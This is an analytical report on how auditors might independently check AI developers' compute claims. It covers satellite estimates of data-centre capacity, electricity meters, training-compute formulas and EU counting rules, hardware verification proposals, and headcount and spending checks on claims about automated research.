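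One of the near-exact cases also tested only the estimate of cooling capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. Yet the directory page lists only 79 MW of IT power per building. Spare towers may explain much of the difference, but an analyst cannot tell from an image which towers are spares. Assuming that Google needed them all would have led the analyst to overestimate the building's IT power by more than a factor of two.

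Using several sources reduces this risk. Epoch AI had six for Abilene, including direct reports of the power capacity and results from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. With the same PUE and chips as in the table, the range corresponds to 120,000 to 164,000 H100e per building.

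In September 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a total of 618 MW. That is exactly six times the 103 MW per building that Crusoe had reported earlier. The match makes a mistake in either statement less likely, but both companies may have taken the number from the same design documents.

The method's worst published error came from misidentifying equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the large fans outside Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and its cooling model put the site at 1.5 GW. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 meters) across, which makes them close in size to those on Google's towers. Epoch AI's *Microsoft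 Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, using company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip data instead of the cooling model. Epoch AI caught the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but it might have missed an error of 50%.

A figure that a company discloses later is a good test of an earlier outside estimate. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers at xAI's second Memphis site, enough to cool about 200 MW, or roughly 110,000 GB200s. In its 2026 share sale filing, xAI's owner, SpaceX, described the site's first cluster as about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as server power and adds overhead to get 239 MW of IT power.

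In January 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI replied that images showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Within days, images had shown that Musk's figure was about three times too high. Epoch AI now dates the second cluster, which is similar in size to the first, to April, and estimates that the site passed 900 MW in June. Musk may have been describing the planned capacity, but an auditor would still have had to ask him about the difference.

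A later comparison is less clear. *SpaceX*, Heffernan's article on a trading website, cites a quarterly filing in which SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate compute draw" at the end of June, meaning the power that its installed chips could draw. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts that site's IT power at 340 MW. Adding Colossus 2's 946 MW, less overhead, gives about 1,130 MW of server power, so SpaceX's figure is 24% higher.

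Musk's list of the chips at both sites in September may explain the gap. By Epoch AI's figures for server power, those chips would draw 1,370 MW, or about 1.4 GW. The list has 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI counted 440,000 there in June. SpaceX may have installed the other 110,000 before the end of June, possibly before it had the cooling to run them. An auditor could settle this by comparing the delivery notes with the dates the chips started running.

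### Sites and users that images miss

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database covered an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026. The 90% interval was 30% to 79%, so the missing share could be anywhere from about a fifth to 70%. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put coverage at roughly 15%, when the database listed 13 American sites.

Epoch AI expects to miss many data centers below 100 MW, and sites are harder to analyze where authorities do not publish permits. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious outdoor fans to look for in satellite images. A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in under three weeks and needs only about 83 MW of IT power if built from GB200s. A developer could therefore train a model above the American legal thresholds at a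 site too small to attract attention.

Images also do not show who uses the chips. Colossus 2 serves SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI only as a "likely" user of Fairwater. The Federation of American Scientists describes the doubts of Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from images. The federation largely accepts this for indoor equipment but defends using images to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity.

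Even so, images can provide a lower bound on a developer's capacity, while chip purchases provide an upper bound. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, with Anthropic as the main or only user. If Anthropic had reported a total of 300,000 H100e for that date, the estimate for this campus alone would have contradicted it. The lower bound rises as the auditor identifies more sites, but each one adds uncertainty about who uses it.

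### What OpenAI's gigawatts mean in chips

OpenAI has published its total compute as electrical power. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She was arguing that revenue follows compute, and annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion to more than $20 billion over the same period. She did not specify whether the figures were for IT power or facility power, or whether they were averages or year-end totals.

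Epoch AI treats OpenAI's power figures as year-end totals and considers it 90% likely that they refer to IT power rather than facility power. If they were facility power, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia had sold shortly before, since OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts.

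A megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's 0.6 GW in 2024 would support 413,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is 384,000, presumably because some of the chips were older and less efficient. OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025, and the estimate for that year is about 1.36 million H100e higher, at 1.74 million. That is roughly 1,040 H100e for each added megawatt, so about two thirds of the new power probably went to newer Blackwell chips.

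Friar rounded the figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by up to 50 MW, which is 25% of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 figure.

These estimates are based on OpenAI's own gigawatt figures, so using them to test its reported capacity would be circular. The estimate from cloud spending nearly matches the power estimate for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 it is about a third higher, at 506,000 H100e. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, so neither is clearly wrong, but the gap for 2024 justifies only moderate confidence in this check.

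An independent test of the 1.9 GW figure would add up the power of the sites that OpenAI uses. At the end of 2025, Abilene had two working buildings with 206 MW of IT power, or 11% of the total. The rest was spread across data centers belonging to Microsoft and other providers, where outsiders often cannot tell how much of a site OpenAI rents.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. The figure does not come from Anthropic itself, but OpenAI had a reason to understate its competitor's capacity. Epoch AI's estimate that the Indiana campus had over 600 MW of IT power in late 2025 gives the figure some support.

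### What electricity meters would add

Cooling equipment and generators show the most computing a site could run. A meter records how much electricity the site used and when. These readings help an auditor check a developer's claim that its chips were idle, which the developer might make to explain why it trained less than its capacity would allow.

Suppose an Abilene building with 103 MW of IT power used 250 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a 92-day quarter. At an average PUE of 1.25, the computing equipment used 200 GWh. That is an average of 90.6 MW, or 88% of capacity. If servers draw 25% of their capacity when idle and 90% when busy, they were busy for about 97% of the quarter. If they had been busy only half the time, the building would have used about 163 GWh.

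The auditor also needs a source for the PUE. If the true average was 1.35, the same meter reading would mean that the servers were busy 87% of the time, which would still contradict a claim of 50%. The auditor could avoid most of this uncertainty by using a meter on the computing equipment itself, which many operators already have to calculate PUE.

The number of operations depends on how fast the chips ran as well as how many hours they were busy. If the building's 127,000 H100e were busy 97% of the time, they could have performed about 1.9 × 10^27 8-bit operations at peak speed, or 5.8 × 10^26 at 30% of peak. A chip that is waiting for data from memory can draw a lot of power while calculating slowly. Meter readings narrow the estimate of how long the chips worked, but the auditor needs the developer's logs or an independent benchmark to estimate their speed.

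Changes in a data center's power use over time might indicate what kind of work it is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts when it trained its Llama 3 models. When a data center serves customers, its power use usually follows daily demand. But utility meters often record only 15-minute or hourly totals, which hide changes lasting seconds. Batteries, such as those at Colossus 2, can smooth the load before it reaches the utility's meter. Running research when customer demand is low can also hide the daily pattern.

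Several parties hold the relevant records, and none of them has all of it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity from the grid | The utility | Power generated on site |
| Gas delivered to on-site turbines | The gas supplier | How efficiently the turbines ran |
| Power used by each building | The data center operator | Which tenant used it, if several share a building |
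| Power used by each server | Usually the chips' owner | The purpose of the work |
| Jobs run on the chips | The developer | Nothing, but the developer is the company under test |

At Abilene, on-site gas turbines supply part of the power, so the utility's bill would understate the site's consumption. The auditor would also need the gas supplier's records or Crusoe's own meters. Colossus 2 gets power from turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

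Utilities generally keep individual customers' readings confidential, and the customer is often the data center operator, so an auditor might need Crusoe's permission as well as OpenAI's. Utilities sometimes publish part of the information. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a May 2025 statement by Memphis Light, Gas and Water that xAI was receiving 150 MW at Colossus and had asked for 150 MW more. Those figures describe the supply available to xAI, so they help with estimating capacity but not electricity use.

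Thermal images might eventually provide a rough substitute for meter readings that nobody will share. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can detect heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, enough to pick out individual buildings. The federation suggests studying whether such images can show activity at data centers. They would show it only at the moments when the satellite passed overhead.

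### How outside measurements changed estimates of methane

Estimates of methane leaks from the American oil and gas industry are a precedent for correcting totals with outside measurements. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long estimated these leaks largely by counting equipment and multiplying by typical emission rates, much as an analyst estimates computing capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed. Companies supply some of the data.

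Alvarez and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, estimated national emissions for 2015 from ground measurements at individual facilities. They checked the results against aircraft observations of areas that produced about 30% of the country's gas. Their estimate of about 13 million tonnes, plus or minus 2 million, was roughly 60% above the EPA's. They concluded that the official method probably missed leaks during abnormal conditions, such as equipment failures.

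Later studies explained part of the gap and found larger gaps in some places. *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production emissions inventories* (Rutherford et al., 2021) traced much of the difference at production sites to storage tanks and leaking equipment. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) covered six regions and found average losses of about 3% of gas production, roughly three times the rate in the government's inventory. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused more than half of well-site emissions. In 2024 the EPA changed its reporting rules to include large abnormal releases.

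The methane gap resulted mainly from a faulty method, and the studies do not show that companies deliberately misreported. A developer that wanted to hide compute could make outside measurement harder by choosing small sites or hiding that it is the tenant. But methane researchers had to fly over hundreds of thousands of sites because most wells have no instrument that records leaks. Data centers already have billing meters, so the main obstacle to measuring them is getting permission to see the readings.

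## Independent estimates of the compute used to train a model

Chip purchases, invoices and power readings show how much computing capacity a developer had, but the legal thresholds apply to the number of operations used to train one model. Capacity doesn't determine that number, because a developer can devote almost any share of its yearly capacity to a single training run. Outsiders estimate the number in two standard ways, either from the size of the model and the amount of training data or from the chips used and how long they ran.

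### Two formulas applied to one model

A language model's parameters are essentially its weights, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model processes the tokens and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each parameter to improve them. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in total:

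Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This holds for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, and only those count toward the compute. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but each token uses 50 billion, an analyst who puts the full trillion into the formula will overestimate the compute by a factor of 20.

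The second formula uses the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization here is a share of peak speed, not of available hours.

Few developers of large models have published the inputs for both formulas. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, which is old but still a good test case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10^25, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25.

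Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for training. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations in that time. The reported total number of operations is about 35% of this.

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database of models, puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30–50%. An auditor who knew only the H100-hours would therefore expect between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations, and Meta's figure falls within that range. If Meta had reported 2 × 10^25, the implied utilization would have been 18%, and the auditor would have asked for an explanation. But the top of the range is 1.67 times the bottom, so if the range is a fair 90% interval, the check would reliably catch an understatement only when the true figure was at least 1.67 times the reported one.

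### Checking the inputs

Meta published the model's weights, so anybody can count the parameters. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for the same model provides a partial check on the rest of the first formula. It gives 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one training sequence of 8,192 tokens, or about 6.5 operations per parameter per token. At that rate, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25 operations, 9% above Meta's figure. The simple formula leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with others in the sequence, and the operations attention needs closely match the difference.

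The model card's total of 39.3 million H100-hours covers three models of different sizes, so calculating the largest model's utilization from that total gives 27%, which is too low. Using the correct hours with the H100's 8-bit peak speed also gives too low a figure, 17%.

The two smaller models show how much utilization can vary within one company. According to the card, Meta trained all three models on more than 15 trillion tokens. The calculation below assumes 15.6 trillion for each.

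| Model | H100-hours | Operations by the first formula | Operations at 16-bit peak speed | Implied utilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 405 billion parameters | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 35% |
| 70 billion | 7.0 million | 6.6 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 26% |
| 8 billion | 1.46 million | 7.5 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 14% |

Some of the hours probably went to work that the first formula doesn't count, such as restarts or later fine-tuning. Meta reported utilization of about 40% during the main phase of pre-training for the largest model. At that rate, the 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have taken about 26.6 million H100-hours, leaving about 4 million for everything else. Whatever the reason, an analyst who applied the largest model's 35% to the smallest one would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.4.

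The card also lists carbon emissions for each model. All three figures equal the H100-hours multiplied by 700 watts and by about 0.41 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the hours, so they don't provide an independent check on the hours.

Electricity meter readings would provide an independent check on the chip-hours Meta reported. Epoch AI estimates a training cluster's power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.08 to cover the rest of the data center. By that method, Meta's reported hours would have used at most about 42 gigawatt-hours. No outside record shows the number of tokens. Meta could have understated both the tokens and the hours and still reached a plausible utilization, so the agreement between the two formulas shows only that Meta's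 numbers are consistent with each other.

### Closed models

For most of the leading models of 2025 and 2026, outsiders know neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens. Even if they knew both, the first formula would leave out a growing share of the compute.

The formula leaves out the compute a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the standard approximation that generating a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six. If a model needs 64 attempts of similar length to produce one acceptable answer, and the developer trains it only on that answer, generating the attempts takes 128 operations per parameter for each token of the answer, about 21 times as many as the learning step. Harder problems need more attempts, and outsiders rarely know how many.

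Synthetic data, which is text generated by a model for use in training, causes a similar problem. The compute needed to produce it depends on the size of the model that generated it and on how much of the text the developer threw away. Discarded training runs leave no trace in the finished model, so only records of chip use would reveal them.

When a developer publishes too little for either formula, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute in models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. It combines many benchmarks and checks the curves against results not used to fit them. A developer with unusually efficient training methods would get high scores from little compute, so this method would make an honest report look too low. Epoch AI reduces the problem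 by comparing models of similar efficiency, but closed developers tend to keep their efficiency secret.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by the width of their 90% intervals. The last column applies the detection rule from the section on analytical procedures.

| Grade | The true figure is probably within a factor of | Typical case | Understatement that a check would catch 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
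| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the details, or only utilization is uncertain | 9-fold |
| Likely | 10 | Some further detail is missing, such as the number format | 100-fold |
| Speculative | 31 | Training time and hardware are both guesses | About 1,000-fold |

Under these rules, Llama 3.1 405B would rank as Confident. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate because its training time and hardware are known only from secondhand reports. A newer model whose developer has disclosed neither would get the same grade. A Speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP has an interval from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so it is almost no help in determining whether the model is above or below the American legal threshold.

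The grades may make some compute estimates look less certain than they are, since each grade describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size). Even so, utilization remains a weak point. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models when it analyzed why training compute has grown, and it left those estimates out of its main results partly because the data were poor.

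An auditor with access to the company could replace most of these guesses with records. The remaining disagreements would mainly be about what to count.

### Why two honest counts can differ

The chips can perform many more operations than the first formula gives. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them repeats the whole forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to eight, an increase of a third.

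Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a run declared as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. That figure would be right if the backward pass took as much compute as the forward pass. It is usually assumed to take twice as much, in which case one full recomputation of the forward pass would bring the total to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP.

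*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run in which the software reported 26% utilization while hardware measurements gave 34%. The software's formula ignored recomputation, and after engineers corrected it, the software reported 33%. An auditor comparing a developer's count with readings from its chips could find a similar gap even if nobody had misstated anything.

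The estimate depends even more on which stages are counted. One example is a hypothetical model that uses 500 billion parameters for every token and generates its own synthetic data.

| Work | Operations per parameter per token | FLOP | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on 25 trillion tokens | 6 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, most of them discarded | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
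| Generating 20 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning | 2 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Learning from 5 trillion of those tokens | 6 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Recomputing activations for the 30 trillion tokens in training | 2 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| An earlier run, abandoned after 10 trillion tokens | 6 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

A developer that counted only pre-training would report 7.5 × 10^25 operations and stay below the 10^26 threshold. An auditor who multiplied the chips' working hours by their measured speed would get 1.8 × 10^26, about 2.4 times as much, and might wrongly suspect that the developer was hiding a second model.

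Laws and proposals differ on which compute counts as training compute. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the 2023 US executive order on AI did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, while the EU AI Act probably includes it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) raises the same question about all training after pre-training. The question was mostly theoretical at the time, and the exception the paper cites is a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took twice as much compute as its pre-training. The Illinois law described earlier includes reinforcement learning, so it would cover the hypothetical model even though the model's pre-training alone falls below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed for the final version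 of a system, which excludes the abandoned run.

Some proposed international agreements would require two separate measurements of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP in total and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so inspectors would have to decide where pre-training ends. Two others limit processing speed as well as total compute, with bans above 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, roughly the speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The speed limits would be easier to check, because an inspector could use chip counts and power readings without knowing how long a run lasted.

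### The European Commission's counting rules

The European Commission (2025) gives the most detailed official guidance on counting compute, in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex gives examples of what a provider must count and what it may leave out.

| Must count | May leave out |
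| --- | --- |
| Compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters | Recomputation of activations to save memory |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of earlier models whose weights the provider merged into the new one or started from | Training of a parent model used in distillation, where one model learns from another's output |
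| | Training of reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning |
| | Evaluations, and failed experiments that only taught people something |

Under the rule on discarded data, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning would presumably apply to rejected answers in reinforcement learning. The hypothetical model's count would then be 1.2 × 10^26. The abandoned run would not count unless the final model reused its weights.

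These broader rules apply when a provider is working out whether its model exceeds the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For other models, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters.

Providers may use either formula, and the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of number format. It accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The margin allows for the difficulty of estimating compute before training has finished, but it applies to every estimate. If the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, a provider could report 0.8 × 10^25 and still be within the margin.

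The 30% allowance more than covers the 9% that attention added to Llama 3.1 405B, but it is slightly too small for full recomputation, which adds a third. Before applying the test, an auditor therefore has to ask whether the provider included recomputation.

A wrong guess about utilization can by itself push an estimate past the margin of error the Commission allows. In one of its worked examples, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100-hours by the chip's 16-bit peak speed and an assumed utilization of 50%, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters. If the true utilization were 30%, the estimate would be 67% too high. At the 14% implied for Meta's smallest model, it would be more than three times the true figure. A provider can measure its own utilization, but an outsider who has only the chip-hours cannot expect to meet the Commission's standard.

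### Estimating operations from sensor readings

Sensors on the chips might allow an inspector to estimate the number of operations without seeing the developer's code or data. In July 2026 a research fellow reported an early test on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer from Nvidia that draws at most 25 watts. Every 1.5 seconds the program read the board's power use and how often its memory controller was busy. It then calculated:

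Operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) ÷ energy per operation

To find the constants in this formula, the fellow first trained small language models on random tokens in 26 jobs with different settings and known numbers of operations. The fellow kept the 21 jobs that had the graphics processor busy at least 80% of the time, since a real developer would want to use its chips fully. The fellow used a random 14 of these to set the constants and the other 7 to test the estimates, and repeated this random split 200 times.

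The estimates were off by 4.5% on average, with almost no bias. But in 59% of the 200 rounds, the estimate for at least one of the seven test jobs was off by more than 10%, which suggests about one estimate in ten was that far off. If the same accuracy held on a real cluster, an auditor could catch an understatement of about 16% four times out of five, far better than the auditor could do by guessing utilization.

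The test was far from those conditions. A cluster of 16,384 H100s, the size Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, draws more than 11 megawatts for the chips alone, over 400,000 times the board's maximum. Chips in a cluster also spend energy exchanging data with each other, which a single board doesn't do. All the test jobs used 32-bit numbers, while large training runs use 16-bit or 8-bit ones, which take less energy to process. Constants set on 32-bit work would therefore make the program undercount those operations. The test jobs also resembled the ones used to set the constants, and none was designed to deceive the program. The fellow planned to use a machine with two older data center chips next.

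Sensors would also detect recomputed activations, because the chips use energy to compute them. An auditor would have to subtract those operations before comparing the result with a count made under the Commission's rules.

### Chips that keep their own count

Several proposals would build compute measurement into the hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that software built into each chip occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the recorded training could have produced the saved weights. They could then calculate the total compute from the verified record.

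Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that observes its work. These processors would pass on signed receipts for the operations behind each piece of data, and the receipts would add up to a model's total. The developer could prove that it had used less than a given amount without revealing the exact figure. This would address one of the main objections to reporting compute, that the figure is a trade secret, but somebody would still have to decide which operations the receipts include.

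The hardware is not ready. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the feature to all leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in the most advanced AI development. If chip makers began in January 2027, this would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding a separate device to existing chips would be faster, but the device might be easier for an attacker to disconnect. Shavit notes that many of the chips already sold lack the security features his design requires, and that governments may not be able to locate them all. Training runs small enough to fit on those chips would not be counted.

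## Headcount, spending and usage as checks on reported research activity

Developers and regulators agree on what an operation is, though they may disagree about which operations to count toward a model's training compute. Research activity has no agreed unit, so a developer has to invent a measure before it can report that activity. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in September 2026.

### What the companies claim

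| Claim | Definition | Who measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Work that Claude leads while people supervise it, a level Anthropic calls AL4 | Anthropic, which used its own models to rate the work |
| About 30,000 agents run at once at Anthropic | AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, counted at one moment | Anthropic |
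| OpenAI has an "automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI |

The 26% depends on how Anthropic weights the work. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 tasks in a month. Claude leads 26 of them, which would have taken a person one hour each, and people lead the other 74, which take four hours each. Claude's share is 26% of the tasks but 8% of the hours. Weighting the tasks by the compute they used would give a third number.

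An auditor could test the ratings by drawing a random sample of work from the company's records and having people, or another developer's model, rate it without seeing Anthropic's ratings. About 300 items would be enough to estimate a share near 26% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. This would detect biased ratings, but not work that the company left out of its records.

OpenAI's claim is harder to check because it describes a system's ability but not how much research the system does. A system could do such tasks reliably and still do very little of OpenAI's research. An auditor would need to know how many tasks the system had attempted, how often it failed and how much help people gave it.

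### Research compute by subtraction

If outsiders can't measure research directly, an auditor can try to estimate how much compute is left for it. Tom's Hardware did this for Anthropic for the first half of 2025 and of 2026, subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and free users from the compute bill. The last two rows of the table show how a 17% error in the total would change each remainder.

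| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| A 17% error in the total | $0.40 billion | $1.52 billion |
| That error as a share of the remainder | 33% | 26% |

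When the auditor subtracts the serving costs, the dollar error stays the same but becomes a larger percentage of what remains. The percentage error in the remainder equals the percentage error in the total divided by the remainder's share of the total. For Anthropic in 2026 that share is 66%, so a 17% error becomes about 26%. For a company that spent only a fifth of its compute on research, a 17% error would become 85%. Subtraction is therefore less accurate for developers that claim to do little research.

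Errors in the serving costs matter less here. If the auditor's estimate of the combined cost of serving paying and free customers were off by 20%, the remainder would change by about $0.6 billion, or 10%. If both numbers had independent errors, the typical error in the remainder would be about 28%.

This subtraction is circular as a test of Anthropic's own account. Cloud providers could confirm most of the total, but no outside party meters how much compute goes to customers. An auditor could check revenue against customers' payments, but could not use it to predict serving costs, because the ratio between the two fell by a factor of about six in a year. Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents in the first half of 2026. At the earlier rate, serving customers in the first half of 2026 would have cost $14.3 billion, far more than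 the whole compute bill. Tom's Hardware suggests that more efficient serving explains part of the change, and that a shortage of compute also held serving costs down.

The remainder also covers more than research. Internal use presumably includes Claude helping Anthropic's lawyers and sales staff, and training a commercial model takes compute even if nobody learns anything new from it.

### Headcount and payroll

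Staff numbers are useful evidence because outsiders, such as the tax authorities that receive payroll returns and the banks that process salaries, hold records of them. An auditor can also check headcount against payroll. Suppose a developer reports 1,200 research staff and its audited accounts show research pay of $600 million. Last year's audited cost was $400,000 a person, and pay has since risen 5%, so the auditor expects about 1,430 staff and asks the developer to explain the difference of 230. The developer might have left contractors out of its count, or it might have hired a few very highly paid researchers, which would raise average pay.

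Estimating the amount of research from the number of researchers is much harder. Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman found that fraudulent companies' finances grew faster than physical quantities such as their facilities. By analogy, an auditor might suspect a developer whose reported research grows much faster than its staff. That would have been a sensible warning sign when people did nearly all the work, but now an honest developer with many AI agents would show the same gap as one that exaggerates. A developer that wanted to hide automated research could also report modest growth in line with its headcount, and the auditor would not detect it with this test.

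How much each researcher gets done with AI is very uncertain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, asked what that implies about a researcher's total output, since coding is only part of the job. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and every economic model he tried then showed output more than doubling from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and no second person had checked the mathematics.

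Survey estimates of how much AI raises productivity also vary widely. Participants in a METR (2026) survey reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by a median of three times. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model claimed an average gain of about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An auditor who multiplied headcount by output per person could therefore get expectations that differ by a factor of more than eight for the same staff.

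Shibu (2025) reported in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* in December 2025 that Anthropic had 3,000 employees. This is the only published staff total for Anthropic in these sources, and it does not separate researchers from other staff. If each employee cost $500,000 a year (an assumption), the whole staff would have cost $750 million in half a year, about an eighth of the cost of the compute left for research and internal use. Even if the staff had doubled by 2026, that compute would have cost about four times as much as the staff. Anthropic could therefore expand its research greatly with little effect on its payroll.

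Headcount is more useful for testing claims about human supervision. Supervising each of 30,000 agents for ten minutes a day would take 5,000 hours a day, the full-time work of 625 people. An hour per agent would take 3,750 people, more than Anthropic's staff in December 2025. A developer that claimed such close supervision would have to explain who was doing it.

### What 30,000 agents would need

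Agents leave a physical trace because they run on chips. The number of chips they need depends on how fast each agent produces tokens and how many tokens a chip can produce. If an agent writes 20 to 100 tokens a second and one H100e produces 100 to 1,000 tokens a second across all the agents it serves, then 30,000 agents need between 600 and 30,000 H100e.

| Speed of each agent | 1,000 tokens a second per H100e | 100 tokens a second per H100e |
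| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tokens a second | 600 H100e | 6,000 H100e |
| 100 tokens a second | 3,000 H100e | 30,000 H100e |

These speeds are assumptions. A large model on older chips could be slower than the range, and a small model with many simultaneous users could be faster. But the results are only 0.06% to 3% of a fleet of one million H100e. At $2 per H100e-hour, the agents would cost between $5 million and $263 million in half a year, at most about 4% of Anthropic's $5.93 billion remainder.

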